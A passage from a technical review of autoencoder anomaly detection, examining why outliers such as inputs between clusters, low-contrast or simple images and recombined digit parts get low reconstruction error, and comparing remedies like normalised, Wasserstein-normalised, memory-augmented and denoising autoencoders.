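This function moves inputs on the left towards one cluster and inputs on the right towards the other, and leaves the first coordinate unchanged where x₁ = 0. The input (0, 1) has an error of 1, while (1, 1) and (−1, 1) each have an error of 2.65. The error is therefore lower on the line x₁ = 0 than just to either side of it, but it still rises along the line, reaching 9 at (0, 3). An anomaly on the line is hard to detect only if it is also close to the decoder manifold.

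No point on Bouman's line had a lower error than the best-reconstructed nominal point. This is slightly surprising, because with a one-number code there must be a point of zero error between two attractors. One possible reason is that at least one of the clusters contained no attractor. Another is that the network's output changed so steeply across the gap that the grid missed the zero-error point.

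### Handwritten digits with a two-number code

A grid over all possible images would be far too large, so for MNIST digits Bouman mapped the latent space instead. He trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code, decoded each point on a grid of codes, and measured the reconstruction error of the resulting image. All the convolutional layers used ReLU except the last, which used a sigmoid to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

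One network learned the digits 4, 5 and 7. Its codes for the 4s and 5s formed separate groups, and the 7s filled what might otherwise have been a gap between them. The reconstruction error rose steeply to the right of these groups and slowly in the other directions. But it was very low near the code (−4.2, −5.2), which lay outside the area occupied by the training digits. The image decoded from this point shared some features with the three digits but did not look like any of them.

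A second network was trained only on images of 0 and 1. Its error was low in a very small area where the two groups of codes met, and the image decoded from the point with the lowest error, (0.535, −0.353), was a mixture of a 0 and a 1.

| Training digits | Position of the decoded image's code | Its error | Lowest error of a real training digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | Outside the nominal codes | 0.014 | 8.47 |
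| 0 and 1 | Between the two groups | 0.022 | 1.61 |

These errors must be sums over the pixels, because the average error per pixel cannot exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An error of 8.47 over 784 pixels is about 0.011 per pixel.

In the first network, the best-reconstructed real digit had an error about 600 times that of the decoded image, and in the second about 70 times. These ratios exaggerate the problem, because a real digit's error includes fine detail that a two-number code cannot represent, such as the exact width and slant of each stroke. The decoded images have no such detail, because the decoder generated them from such a code. In a linear autoencoder at its optimum, every decoder output has an error of exactly zero, including the outputs for nominal digits, so any of them would have a lower error than the best-reconstructed real digit.

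A fairer test would compare decoded images with each other. Bouman's map partly allows this, since every point on it shows the error of a decoded image. He describes the low-error spot between 0 and 1 as very small, so its error was unusually low even among decoded images.

The two decoded images are still cases of outlier reconstruction, and an attacker could submit them to the detector. Their error can also stay low when some detail is added. For example, if we turn seven black pixels of the first image white and the encoder still gives it the same code, the error rises from 0.014 to at most about 7.6, which is below the error of every real digit. The maps don't show how often a naturally occurring anomaly would come this close to a decoder output.

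To compare real images with real images, Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and treated the other seven digits as anomalies. They expect an 8 to have a large error because it lies outside the range of images the network can produce, but a 1 may lie close to that range and have a small error. They also enlarged the code from two numbers to nine, because a very small code can merge features that distinguish the nominal digits. If the code is so small that even nominal digits have high errors, the detection threshold has to be high, and an anomaly can go undetected even if it is not reconstructed particularly well.

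Many inputs share each code. In a linear network, for example, the inputs with one code form a hyperplane or a similar flat set. Inputs that share a code also share a reconstruction, and each input's error is its squared distance from that reconstruction, so at most one of them can have an error of zero. Shared codes therefore do not explain the low errors, although Bouman attributes the unwanted reconstruction mostly to them. The low errors must come from where the decoder manifold lies and how the encoder maps points on it.

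Low error away from the training codes can also be desirable. At the edge of the 1s, Bouman found an area with few training codes and low errors where the decoded images were 1s drawn at an unusual diagonal, which a detector should accept. He could not distinguish this area from the one near (−4.2, −5.2) using the latent map alone and had to look at the images.

### Eight clusters on a ring

Yoon and colleagues mapped a larger network on points from eight Gaussian clusters. The cluster centres are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2.83, and neighbouring centres are 2.16 apart. The network was built from residual blocks, each with 1,024 hidden units and a direct connection that adds the block's input to its output. Instead of plotting the error, they converted it into a density:

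p(x) = exp(−e(x)/T) / Ω

The temperature T sets how quickly the density falls as the error rises, and Ω makes the density integrate to one over the square from −4 to 4. A high density on the map therefore means a low error.

With a bottleneck, the autoencoder assigned high density to areas between the clusters. This weakens the idea that low errors in a gap come mainly from idle units in a small network, since this network was deeper than Bouman's and its hidden layers were about 200 times as wide. The ring arrangement also helps separate the effect of being in a gap from the effect of being near the mean. The data mean is at the centre of the ring, 2.61 from the midpoint between two neighbouring clusters and 2.83 from the cluster centres, so closeness to the mean is unlikely to explain any low error between neighbours.

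It is less clear how empty these gaps are. Yoon and colleagues give the covariance of each cluster as √2/4 times the identity matrix, which means a standard deviation of about 0.59. The density halfway between two neighbouring clusters is then 38% of the density at a cluster centre, so a good detector ought to accept many of the points there. If √2/4 was instead the standard deviation, the density halfway is only about 2% of the density at a centre, and low errors there are a real fault. The middle of the ring is nearly empty under either reading.

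When the code had three numbers, more than the two in the input, the autoencoder became almost the identity function, and its error did little to distinguish outliers from other points.

Yoon and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to its codes during training and penalises their deviation from a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. This regularisation kept the model from learning to copy every input when it had a three-number code, but the model still placed some probability between the clusters.

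### Uniform clusters and a missing digit

In an appendix on the causes of outlier reconstruction, Yoon and colleagues drew points from two separate uniform distributions to avoid the ambiguity of overlapping Gaussians. The density between the clusters is exactly zero, so every point there is an outlier even by their strictest definition. In this experiment, which used a one-number code, outliers midway between the clusters had smaller errors than some nominal points. Yoon and colleagues regard principal component analysis as the extreme case of the same bias toward smooth maps, because it reconstructs every outlier on a principal axis.

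The appendix also describes outliers with low error that smoothness between clusters doesn't explain. A digit consists of lines and curves, and an autoencoder can apparently learn to reconstruct these parts separately, whether or not they form a digit. An image made of familiar parts can then have a low error even if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data.

Yoon and colleagues suspect that larger codes encourage this because they use more numbers to represent each image. They tested the idea by training autoencoders on the digits 0 to 8 and treating 9 as the anomaly. The AUC was highest with a code of eight numbers.

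| Code size d | AUC for detecting 9s |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.748 |
| 8 | 0.825 |
| 16 | 0.614 |
| 32 | 0.525 |
| 64 | 0.506 |
| 128 | 0.546 |
| 256 | 0.556 |

They found that the network reconstructed the 9s well only when the code was large. The AUC at d = 2 was therefore probably low because the network also reconstructed the nominal digits badly. The decline above d = 8 fits their explanation, but a larger code also gives the network more capacity overall, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Large codes aren't necessary for outlier reconstruction in general, since it occurred with a one-number code in the two-cluster experiment and with two-number codes in Bouman's MNIST networks.

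### How regularly the regions appear

Low error between clusters is the more consistent of the two findings. It occurred with ReLU and sigmoid units, in small and large networks, and in all four maps of artificial data with several clusters from Bouman and from Yoon and colleagues. The size of the low-error region and the error within it varied. Bouman's ReLU network reconstructed an area between clusters well. In his sigmoid network, the low error lay along a line, where it was lower than for many nominal points but not all.

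Low error far beyond the data depends more on the type of unit than low error in gaps does. It appeared in Bouman's ReLU maps of the single cluster and the parabola, but not in his sigmoid map of the single cluster. Yamaç and colleagues interpret both kinds of low error as the same fault, a range of possible outputs that is too broad. That description fits both, but an engineer may need to treat them separately, because sigmoid units seem to have prevented low error far beyond the data while leaving it in the gaps.

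On MNIST, neither kind of region appeared reliably. How easily Bouman could detect out-of-bounds reconstruction depended on the random seed and on which digits he chose as nominal. In some runs, a region of low error disappeared in one epoch and came back in the next. He gives examples but no count over many seeds, so we cannot estimate how often a newly trained network would have such a region.

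Average detection scores can hide these changes. When Yoon and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on the digits 0 to 8 for between 10 and 200 epochs, its AUC for detecting 9s stayed between 0.532 and 0.581. An AUC averages over thousands of images, so it can stay nearly constant while the error at a particular point rises and falls. Two networks could therefore get the same score on a fixed set of anomalies and still miss different inputs.

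## Blank images, simple images and new combinations of familiar parts

Unlike points in a plane, which differ only in position, images also differ in brightness, contrast, detail and the shapes they contain, and each of these can affect the reconstruction error. Yoon and colleagues tested autoencoders on many kinds of outlier image, and no single cause explains all the results. The table compares some of their AUCs with those of PixelCNN++, a density model that predicts an image pixel by pixel and whose anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood.

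| Training data | Outliers | Autoencoder | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Uniform grey | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.175 | 0.074 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.650 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Noise | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All MNIST digits | Uniform grey | 0.934 | 0.982 |
| All MNIST digits | Half-digits | 0.523 | 0.154 |
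| All MNIST digits | Chimeras | 0.761 | 0.334 |
| MNIST without the 1s | 1s | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| MNIST without the 9s | 9s | 0.537 | 0.497 |
| MNIST without the 2s | 2s | 0.843 | 0.663 |

Yoon and colleagues gave each uniform image a single brightness, drawn at random between black (0) and white (1). They made the half-digits by blacking out the top or bottom half of a digit. A chimera joins the top of one digit to the bottom of a different one, with a black strip in between.

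A network that generalises well may reconstruct outliers as accurately as nominal images, which would explain the AUCs close to 0.5 for the 9s and half-digits. Good generalisation alone would not explain the AUCs far below 0.5 for the 1s, or for the uniform images and house numbers when the network was trained on photographs.

Changing the type of autoencoder made little difference on the photographs. Denoising, variational and Wasserstein autoencoders all had AUCs of 0.002 or less on the uniform images and between 0.168 and 0.191 on the house numbers.

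### Why closeness to the mean is not enough

Closeness to the data mean could explain the low error of the black image in the 2019 experiments, but it does not explain the result for uniform images and photographs. In CIFAR-10, pixel values average a little under 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If we treat the mean image as uniform grey at 0.5, the average photograph's squared distance from it is about 0.25² = 0.0625 per pixel value, and that of a uniform image of brightness c is (c − 0.5)². Uniform images darker than 0.25 or brighter than 0.75 are therefore further from the mean than the average photograph. They make up half of the test set, yet almost all the uniform images had lower errors than the photographs.

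The geometry of the linear case better explains why uniform images are reconstructed well. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness, so a linear autoencoder should retain a direction close to uniform brightness. Uniform images then have low errors even when they are far from the mean.

The same reasoning explains why uniform images are easier to detect when the autoencoder is trained on digits. Pixels near the border are black in nearly every digit, so training does not teach the network to brighten them. If the decoder leaves 100 border pixels black, a uniform image of brightness 0.5 has a total squared error of at least 100 × 0.5² = 25.

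The AUC of 0.934 on these images is compatible with the failure on the black image. Suppose all uniform images darker than some brightness g have lower errors than every digit, and all brighter ones have higher errors. The AUC is then 1 − g, so an AUC of 0.934 means g = 0.066. Such a detector would miss the black image and other very dark ones but catch the other 93%.

### Low contrast

Squared error depends on contrast as well as on how faithfully the network reproduces an image. Let x̄ be the uniform image with the same average brightness as x, and define the contrast of x as the root-mean-square difference between the two. Suppose a network reproduces every image to within 5% of its contrast, so that

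e(x) = 0.05² · ‖x − x̄‖²

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values. If a normal image has a contrast of 0.25, its squared distance from x̄ is 192, and its error is 0.48 when the network reproduces it to within 5% of its contrast. At the same relative accuracy, an image with a contrast of 0.05 has an error of only 0.019, whatever it shows. Even if the network reproduces an outlier of this low contrast only to within 20% of its contrast, the error is 0.31, still below that of the normal image.

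This explains why uniform images of any brightness can have low errors, since their contrast is zero. It may also explain the low errors on house numbers, because they tend to have less contrast than the photographs in CIFAR-10. Noise has high contrast and high errors, as expected. The clothes are simple shapes, but they are bright against a black background, and the autoencoder detected them as outliers better than chance.

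Contrast also matters for defects that cover only part of an image. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels of a 128 × 128 scan and differs from healthy tissue by 0.1 in brightness. If the autoencoder replaces the lesion with healthy tissue, as it should, the lesion adds only 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the total squared error. The rest of the scan adds about 16 if its average squared error is 0.001 per pixel.

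Meissen, Paetzold and colleagues (2022) report that comparing medical images with their reconstructions pixel by pixel fails for anomalies whose intensity is close to that of the surrounding tissue. Meissen (2023) warns in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score* that errors from imperfect reconstruction can easily overshadow those from the anomaly. A low error can therefore occur even when the network has not reproduced the anomaly.

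### Small activations

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposes a related explanation based on the norm of the input. Within one linear region of a ReLU autoencoder, f(x) = Γx + B for some matrix Γ and vector B, so the triangle inequality gives

‖x − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

Here ‖I − Γ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix I − Γ can lengthen a vector. Zhou concludes that inputs with smaller norms tend to have smaller errors. The clearest example is an all-zero image, which an autoencoder without biases returns exactly.

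However, the inequality gives only an upper limit on the error. An input with a large norm can have zero error, like the remote points in the linear case. If the network has biases, an input close to zero has an error of about ‖B‖, which can be large.

The norm also cannot explain the result for uniform images and photographs. With the round figures above, the average squared pixel value in a photograph is about 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.31. Uniform images brighter than 0.56 have a larger norm than such a photograph, and they make up 44% of the test set. A white image has a large norm but no contrast, so contrast fits these results better.

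Zhou's own evidence is stronger because it concerns features rather than pixels. The features are the activations in the next-to-last layer of a classifier, which tend to be smaller for unfamiliar images. Zhou tested an existing autoencoder method with CIFAR-100 photographs as the nominal data and crops of LSUN scene photographs as the outliers. The AUC fell from 0.700 when the method reconstructed pixels to 0.075 when it reconstructed features, which means that the outliers' feature errors were usually lower than those of the nominal images.

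Zhou then divided each error by the norm of the original features:

‖v − f(v)‖ / ‖v‖

The AUC rose to 0.981. On the other four sets of outliers, the AUC ranged from 0.367 to 0.823 before the same change and from 0.948 to 0.986 after it. The features therefore carried useful information about the outliers, but the unscaled error did not reflect it because the activations were small.

### Complexity and likelihood

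Density models also fail on simple images, so the failure is not specific to reconstruction. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) attributes this failure to the images' low complexity, measured as their size after lossless compression, in bits per pixel value. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across all the paper's datasets was below −0.9. Compressed size alone would therefore have detected outliers about as well as the likelihood did.

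Serrà and colleagues also tried to vary complexity directly. Starting with images of random noise, they replaced blocks of pixels, from 2 to 32 pixels wide, with their averages. The likelihood under the density model Glow rose steadily with block size, and they conclude that complexity plays a major role. But averaging independent noise over blocks k pixels wide also divides its standard deviation by k, so the images lose contrast and move towards uniform mid-grey. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of complexity from that of contrast or closeness to the mean.

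Their correction is better evidence. They subtract the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A simple image then counts as normal only if the model assigns it a higher likelihood than a general-purpose compressor would. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this comparison raised the AUC from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers and from 0.024 to 1.000 on images of a single colour.

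The images of clothes suggest that complexity affects reconstruction error differently than it affects likelihood. Serrà and colleagues found that these images were among the most likely under Glow. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, PixelCNN++ had an AUC of only 0.013 on them, while the autoencoder had an AUC of 0.650. When they trained on ImageNet32, a larger and more varied collection of small photographs, the AUCs were 0.004 for PixelCNN++ and 0.915 for the autoencoder.

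A plausible reason is that large black areas take few bits to encode, which raises the likelihood. Squared error depends instead on whether the decoder can produce the image, and a decoder trained on photographs may poorly reproduce a bright shape on pure black. A simple image is therefore not guaranteed to have a low reconstruction error.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes another explanation for the high likelihoods. The region of highest density need not be where samples usually occur. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the mean, but a sample there would be extremely unusual because the squared distance of a sample from the mean is almost always close to 3,072.

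Their test therefore flags inputs whose likelihoods are unusually high or low. A detector based on reconstruction error could likewise flag inputs with unusually low errors. This should catch most of the uniform images in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but not the 9s or half-digits, because many of their errors are in the normal range.

Image complexity also affects diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects the likelihoods these models assign, especially the contributions from steps with little noise, and proposes a likelihood ratio that corrects for complexity. This result is about likelihoods, so it does not show that the models' reconstruction errors have the same bias.

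### New combinations of familiar parts

Outliers made of familiar parts can also have low errors. Yoon and colleagues point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks similar to a 9, so a network trained without 9s may still be able to reconstruct one. The same may apply to photographs, which share edges and smooth shading. Shared features can explain an AUC near 0.5, but on their own they do not explain why house numbers or 1s have lower errors than the nominal images.

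Some digits are also harder to reconstruct than others, which complicates the comparison. In *ARES*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and found much lower errors for 1s than for most other digits. An error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8.

This ordering matches the results for missing digits. The AUC was 0.131 for the 1s and 0.537 for the 9s, compared with 0.843 for the 2s and 0.902 for the 8s. Part of the difference may therefore come from how easy each digit is to reconstruct, even without any new combination of strokes. To measure the effect of leaving a digit out, we would have to compare its error with and without that digit in the training set.

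Code size also matters. For these tests, Yoon and colleagues chose the size that best detected uniform grey images. A code of eight numbers detected the 9s much better, so the 0.537 partly reflects a code size chosen for a different kind of outlier.

The half-digits and chimeras are more direct evidence for recombination, because they contain familiar strokes but are clearly not digits. But a half-digit has about half as much ink as a whole digit. If error were proportional to ink, a half-digit would have about half the error, and the AUC would be well below 0.5. The measured AUC of 0.523 suggests that the network reproduces half-digits less faithfully per unit of ink, and that having less ink keeps their total error close to that of whole digits.

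The autoencoder detects chimeras, which have ink in both halves, with an AUC of 0.761. It therefore responds to the unfamiliar combination or to the black strip in the middle, but in about a quarter of comparisons it still reconstructs the chimera better than the normal image. PixelCNN++ does worse than chance on both kinds of image, possibly because the added black areas are easy to predict.

### Changing one property at a time

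Comparisons between whole datasets change many properties at once. The following tests would help separate the explanations.

| Test | Properties of the test image | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Halve each pixel's difference from the image's average brightness | Same shapes and average brightness, but half the contrast | Error falls to about a quarter if contrast is the main cause |
| Use an image made of a few large black and white blocks | High contrast, but easy to compress | Low error if complexity is the main cause |
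| Add faint noise to a uniform grey image | Low contrast, but hard to compress | Low error if contrast is the main cause |
| Cut a digit in half and insert the same black strip as in a chimera | Familiar combination of strokes, with the same gap | Lower error than a chimera if the new combination matters |

In the first test, the squared error falls to exactly a quarter if the autoencoder is linear and reconstructs the uniform image x̄ without error, because the difference between input and reconstruction halves.

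Chauhan and colleagues (2021) came closest to running the first test in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*. They trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces and measured the reconstruction term of the likelihood for artificial images with different levels of contrast. When the decoder assigned a probability to each of the 256 possible pixel values, high-contrast images scored worse than low-contrast ones, as the contrast explanation predicts. When the decoder instead used the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which treats pixel values as numbers between 0 and 1, high-contrast images scored better.

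The reversal happened because some scores depend on brightness even when the reconstruction is perfect. The ordinary Bernoulli score, also known as binary cross-entropy, is a simple example:

−[x · ln x + (1 − x) · ln(1 − x)]

Under binary cross-entropy, a perfectly reconstructed pixel scores 0 if it is black or white but about 0.69 if it is mid-grey. A perfectly reconstructed 28 × 28 image therefore scores about 543 if it is uniformly mid-grey and 0 if it is black. Squared error does not have this bias, because it is zero for every perfect reconstruction.

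Chauhan and colleagues also changed the contrast of real images without changing their content, by stretching each image's pixel values so that the 5th percentile became black and the 95th became white. Together with a correction for pixel brightness, this raised the AUCs of the network trained on faces from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88 on four other sets of photographs. Detection also improved when they stretched only the test images and left the network unchanged. This is good evidence that contrast contributes to the failure, at least for the likelihoods of variational autoencoders.

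Contrast is only part of the explanation. After both corrections, a network trained on CIFAR-10 still had AUCs between 0.37 and 0.66 on the other photographs. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training images, in which objects have no fixed position. When they trained separate networks on four of the ten categories, the average AUC rose by 0.06 to 0.20.

They also shifted traffic sign images by up to 10 pixels in each direction, with pixels that left one side reappearing on the other. This keeps all the pixel values, and therefore the contrast, while hardly changing the complexity. Yet the network trained on traffic signs gave the shifted images consistently lower likelihoods. Only the positions of the shapes were unfamiliar, so a network trained on carefully aligned images may reconstruct familiar parts well only where they usually occur.

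## Training methods that raise the error outside the data

Ordinary training doesn't penalise low reconstruction error outside the data, whether it occurs between clusters, near the data mean or on simple images. Most remedies add such a penalty. Real anomalies aren't available during training, so these methods get substitutes by altering nominal inputs or by searching for inputs that the network already reconstructs well. A method can raise the error in a region only if its substitutes reach that region or the network generalises to it from substitutes elsewhere.

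### The normalised autoencoder

Yoon and colleagues train the density that they used for their maps of eight clusters:

p(x) = exp(−e(x)/T) / Ω, where Ω = ∫ exp(−e(x)/T) dx

Training by maximum likelihood minimises the average of −log p(x) over the nominal data, which is

(1/T) · (mean of e over the data) + log Ω

The first part is the ordinary training loss divided by T. The second part grows as the network reconstructs more of the space well. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights is

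∇ log Ω = (1/Ω) ∫ ∇ exp(−e(x)/T) dx = −(1/T) ∫ p(x) ∇e(x) dx

The last integral is the mean of ∇e over samples from p, so the gradient of the whole loss is

(1/T) · [mean of ∇e over the data − mean of ∇e over samples from p]

Gradient descent therefore lowers the error on the data and raises it on samples from the model's distribution, p. These samples are most common where the error is low, so they will include outliers from any large region of well-reconstructed outliers. The two means cancel when p matches the distribution of the data.

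Suppose the input space consists of three regions of equal size: two clusters, each containing half the data, and an empty gap between them. A network that copies everything has zero error in all three, so each has probability 1/3 under p. A third of the samples drawn from p then fall in the gap, where there are no data to offset them, so training raises the error there. Once that error reaches 4T, the gap's probability is below 1% and training does little to raise the error further.

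This only works if the network is flexible enough to have a higher error in the gap than on both sides of it. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalised autoencoder, with a code at least as large as the input, becomes a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. In the linear example with clusters at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), normalisation solves the problem at the remote point (30, 0), where the error is then about 49 times the nominal average. But a Gaussian is densest at its mean, so the empty midpoint between the clusters still has an error of zero.

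Continuity also limits what normalisation can do in non-linear networks. With a one-number code, there is always a fixed point between two attractors, so normalisation can narrow the region of low error around that point but can't remove the region. Few samples fall in a very narrow region, so training does little to narrow it further.

### Where the samples start

Exact sampling from p is not feasible for images. Yoon and colleagues approximate it with a Markov chain that repeats the step

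x ← x − (λ/T) · ∇e(x) + σ · (random noise)

The gradient moves x towards lower error, and the noise lets it reach other regions. With suitable values of λ and σ, the chain's samples eventually follow the distribution p wherever the chain starts. But training needs fresh samples at every update, so the chains have to be short and therefore stay close to their starting points.

Contrastive divergence, a common training method, starts each chain at a training point. If the network has a false mode (a region of low error with no data in it) in a gap between clusters, a chain has to reach it before training can raise the error there. In the experiment with eight clusters on a ring, the trained density kept a false mode in the middle of the ring because the middle was too far away for the chains to reach. For two-dimensional data, Yoon and colleagues list chains of 30 steps with noise of 0.1 per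 step. This noise alone moves a chain by about 0.55 in each coordinate, but the middle of the ring is 2.83 from the cluster centres. If there is also a ridge of high error in between, the gradient pushes the chain back towards the data.

Continuing the chains from the previous update did not solve the problem. The chains became correlated and covered only some of the clusters at a time. Restarting some chains from random noise gave good samples but a poor density estimate.

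Yoon and colleagues instead start on the decoder manifold. An input with error e(x) is at most √e(x) away from this manifold, so any false mode must be close to some output of the decoder. Their method draws a random code z and runs a short chain in the latent space, which lowers

H(z) = e(D(z))

The method searches the latent space for a starting point, using the error of the decoded output. It then decodes the resulting code and continues the chain in the input space. The search covers the d dimensions of the latent space instead of the n dimensions of the input space, and it can begin at a code far from those of the training data. For example, it can find the code halfway between two clusters without crossing the gap between them in the input space.

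On images, the sampler adds far less noise than the theory requires for its step size, so the chain moves mostly towards lower error and favours the lowest errors. This probably helps it find outliers that the network reconstructs well, but it also means that the trained error is not an exact log-density.

### Results of the normalised autoencoder

Yoon and colleagues tested autoencoders with one MNIST digit left out of training at a time. The normalised autoencoder had an average AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary one. Its average AUC was only 0.679 when the sampling chains started at training points and 0.682 when they continued from earlier samples, so nearly all of the improvement came from where the chains started.

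Yoon and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.919 for the 1s, which an ordinary autoencoder reconstructs better than the digits it was trained on, and 0.934 for the 9s. It also detected new combinations of familiar parts, with AUCs of 0.999 for half-digits and 0.992 for chimeras. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUC was 0.963 on images of constant grey and 0.920 on house numbers, so the method also corrects much of the bias towards simple images. Yoon and colleagues think this is because simple images tend to lie on the decoder manifold, where the sampling can reach them.

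The normalised autoencoder is sensitive to its settings. In shorter training runs with 9 as the anomaly, Yoon and colleagues found that its AUC was 0.552 without ordinary training beforehand and 0.945 after 50 epochs of it. Dropping the restriction that every code must have length 1 lowered the AUC from 0.957 to 0.662. The method also did badly with small codes. With eight numbers per code, its AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.825 for an ordinary autoencoder. With 32 numbers, its AUC was 0.926, compared with 0.525. Adding normalisation to a network with a tight bottleneck may therefore make it worse at detecting anomalies.

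Choosing these settings requires some examples of outliers. Yoon and colleagues used grey images to select the models for the missing digits, and padded digits to select the models for photographs. The ordinary autoencoder had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute scores may be better than an engineer without any outliers could achieve.

An epoch of training on MNIST took ten minutes on one graphics processor, so the usual 50 epochs took more than eight hours, in addition to 100 epochs of ordinary training. Detection takes no longer than before, since it needs only a single pass through the network.

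### A more stable loss

The CMS Collaboration tested the normalised autoencoder on detecting semivisible jets and found that training was unstable. Semivisible jets are hypothetical sprays of particles, some of which are invisible. The nominal data were simulated jets from pairs of top quarks, with eight features per jet. An ordinary autoencoder with a code of six numbers had AUCs close to 0.5, and tightening the bottleneck to between two and five numbers gave similar results.

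Let E₊ be the average error on the data and E₋ the average error on the model's samples. The normalised autoencoder minimises E₊ − E₋, and once E₊ is small, training can keep lowering the difference by raising E₋. An exact sampler would move away from inputs whose error had risen, but a short Markov chain may stay on them. In the collaboration's test, both averages diverged after about 275 epochs. The large errors produced large gradients, which carried the samples to the edge of the region where the chain could run. According to the collaboration, Yoon and colleagues and *A normalized autoencoder for LHC triggers* (Dillon and colleagues, 2023) had also reported this divergence.

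The collaboration first changed the loss to log cosh(E₊ − E₋), which is smallest when the two averages are equal. This prevented the divergence, but after about 4,000 epochs the AUC began to fall, even though the difference between the averages stayed close to zero.

Equal average errors don't guarantee equal distributions. Suppose half of the data are at −3 and half at 3, the samples are spread equally over −3, 0 and 3, and the error is 0.2 at all three points. Then E₊ = E₋ = 0.2, although a third of the samples are in the gap. The distributions still differ by a Wasserstein distance of 1, because turning the samples into the data requires moving a probability of 1/3 by a distance of 3.

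In the collaboration's test, the Wasserstein distance between the data and the samples rose when the AUC started to fall. This gave a stopping rule that required no anomalies. The collaboration then used the distance itself as the loss, which requires backpropagating through every step of the Markov chain. It calls the result the Wasserstein normalised autoencoder.

This version trained without diverging. The distance was smallest when detection was best, and the AUCs over a range of hypothetical signals were at least as good as those of the normalised autoencoders. The AUCs varied by less than 0.02 between random initialisations. The network performed just as well when all its hidden layers were wider than the input, so it didn't need a bottleneck to avoid copying its input.

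The collaboration also swapped the two kinds of jet, training on semivisible jets and testing on top-quark jets. An ordinary autoencoder could not recognise the top-quark jets as anomalous, but the new version could. This suggests that the method reduces the bias towards simpler inputs, though the test used only one pair of datasets.

Calculating the Wasserstein distance slows training. It took about 90% of the time for each batch, and with large batches, training can take up to ten times as long as for a normalised autoencoder. High-dimensional data are a more serious obstacle. The distance between a sample of N points and the distribution it came from can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/n) in n dimensions. With eight features, halving that distance can take 256 times as many points, and with thousands of pixels, no practical batch would be large enough. The collaboration suggests averaging distances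 over one-dimensional projections instead, but leaves this for future work.

### Stored prototypes

Gong and colleagues' memory-augmented autoencoder (2019) changes the network instead of generating outliers. It stores prototype codes of the nominal data, and the decoder reconstructs each input from these instead of from the encoder's code. The reconstruction of an anomaly should therefore resemble nominal data and have a large error.

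The error in the gaps between clusters depends on how freely the network can combine the prototypes. Suppose the nominal data fill the intervals from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, and the network stores the prototypes −3 and 3. If it must choose one of them, the midpoint 0 has a squared error of 9, but if it can average them, it can reconstruct the midpoint exactly.

Allowing only one prototype at a time makes nominal data harder to reconstruct. In this example, the nominal inputs 2 and 4 have errors of 1. Ten evenly spaced prototypes per cluster would lower the largest nominal error to 0.01, but if each cluster filled a ten-dimensional cube, the same spacing would require 10¹⁰ prototypes. Yoon and colleagues also object that the memory limits how well the model generalises, so the error on nominal inputs can be large.

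They couldn't test the memory-augmented autoencoder because its training code was not available, so they used the vector-quantised autoencoder as a substitute. Yamaç and colleagues include the memory-augmented autoencoder itself in a comparison. With one CIFAR-10 category as nominal, its average AUC was 0.585, almost the same as a variational autoencoder's 0.583. This is weak evidence about inputs between nominal clusters, because the anomalies were photographs from other categories.

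### Noise

When a denoising autoencoder recovers the clean input, its reconstruction error on the noisy input is the squared length of the noise. Training therefore raises the error in regions where noisy inputs fall. Whether this makes the error high in a gap in the data depends on how often noisy inputs fall there.

Take two equally common clean points at −3 and 3, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The best output for a noisy input x is the average of the two clean points, weighted by how likely each is to have produced x:

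f(x) = 3 tanh(3x/σ²)

The table shows how this ideal denoiser behaves and how much of the training data would reach the middle of the gap. The threshold is again 0.1.

| σ | Noisy inputs within 0.5 of the midpoint | Inputs around the midpoint with error below 0.1 | Error at the clean point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | within 0.009 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.6% | within 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 6.6% | within 0.26 | 0.004 |
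| 3 | 8.1% | within 2.2 | 0.51 |

Zeno and colleagues found that with weak noise, a network does not learn this ideal function because it gets almost no examples from the gap. With strong noise, it gets many examples there, but they come from both clusters, so the best output for an input near the middle is also near the middle. Minimizing the training loss then leads to low error in the gap. In this one-dimensional example, a range of noise levels between these two is useful.

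In images, that range may not exist. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of 784 pixels has a total length of about 5.6, but its component in any particular direction has a standard deviation of only 0.2. If two digits are a distance of 10 apart, reaching the midpoint between them requires a component of 5 in that direction, which is 25 standard deviations. Adding noise therefore produces points around the data but practically never in the gaps between digits.

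The measurements are consistent with this. In Yoon and colleagues' test with missing digits, denoising raised the average AUC from 0.677 to 0.731, far less than normalisation did.

### Artificial defects and correction as projection

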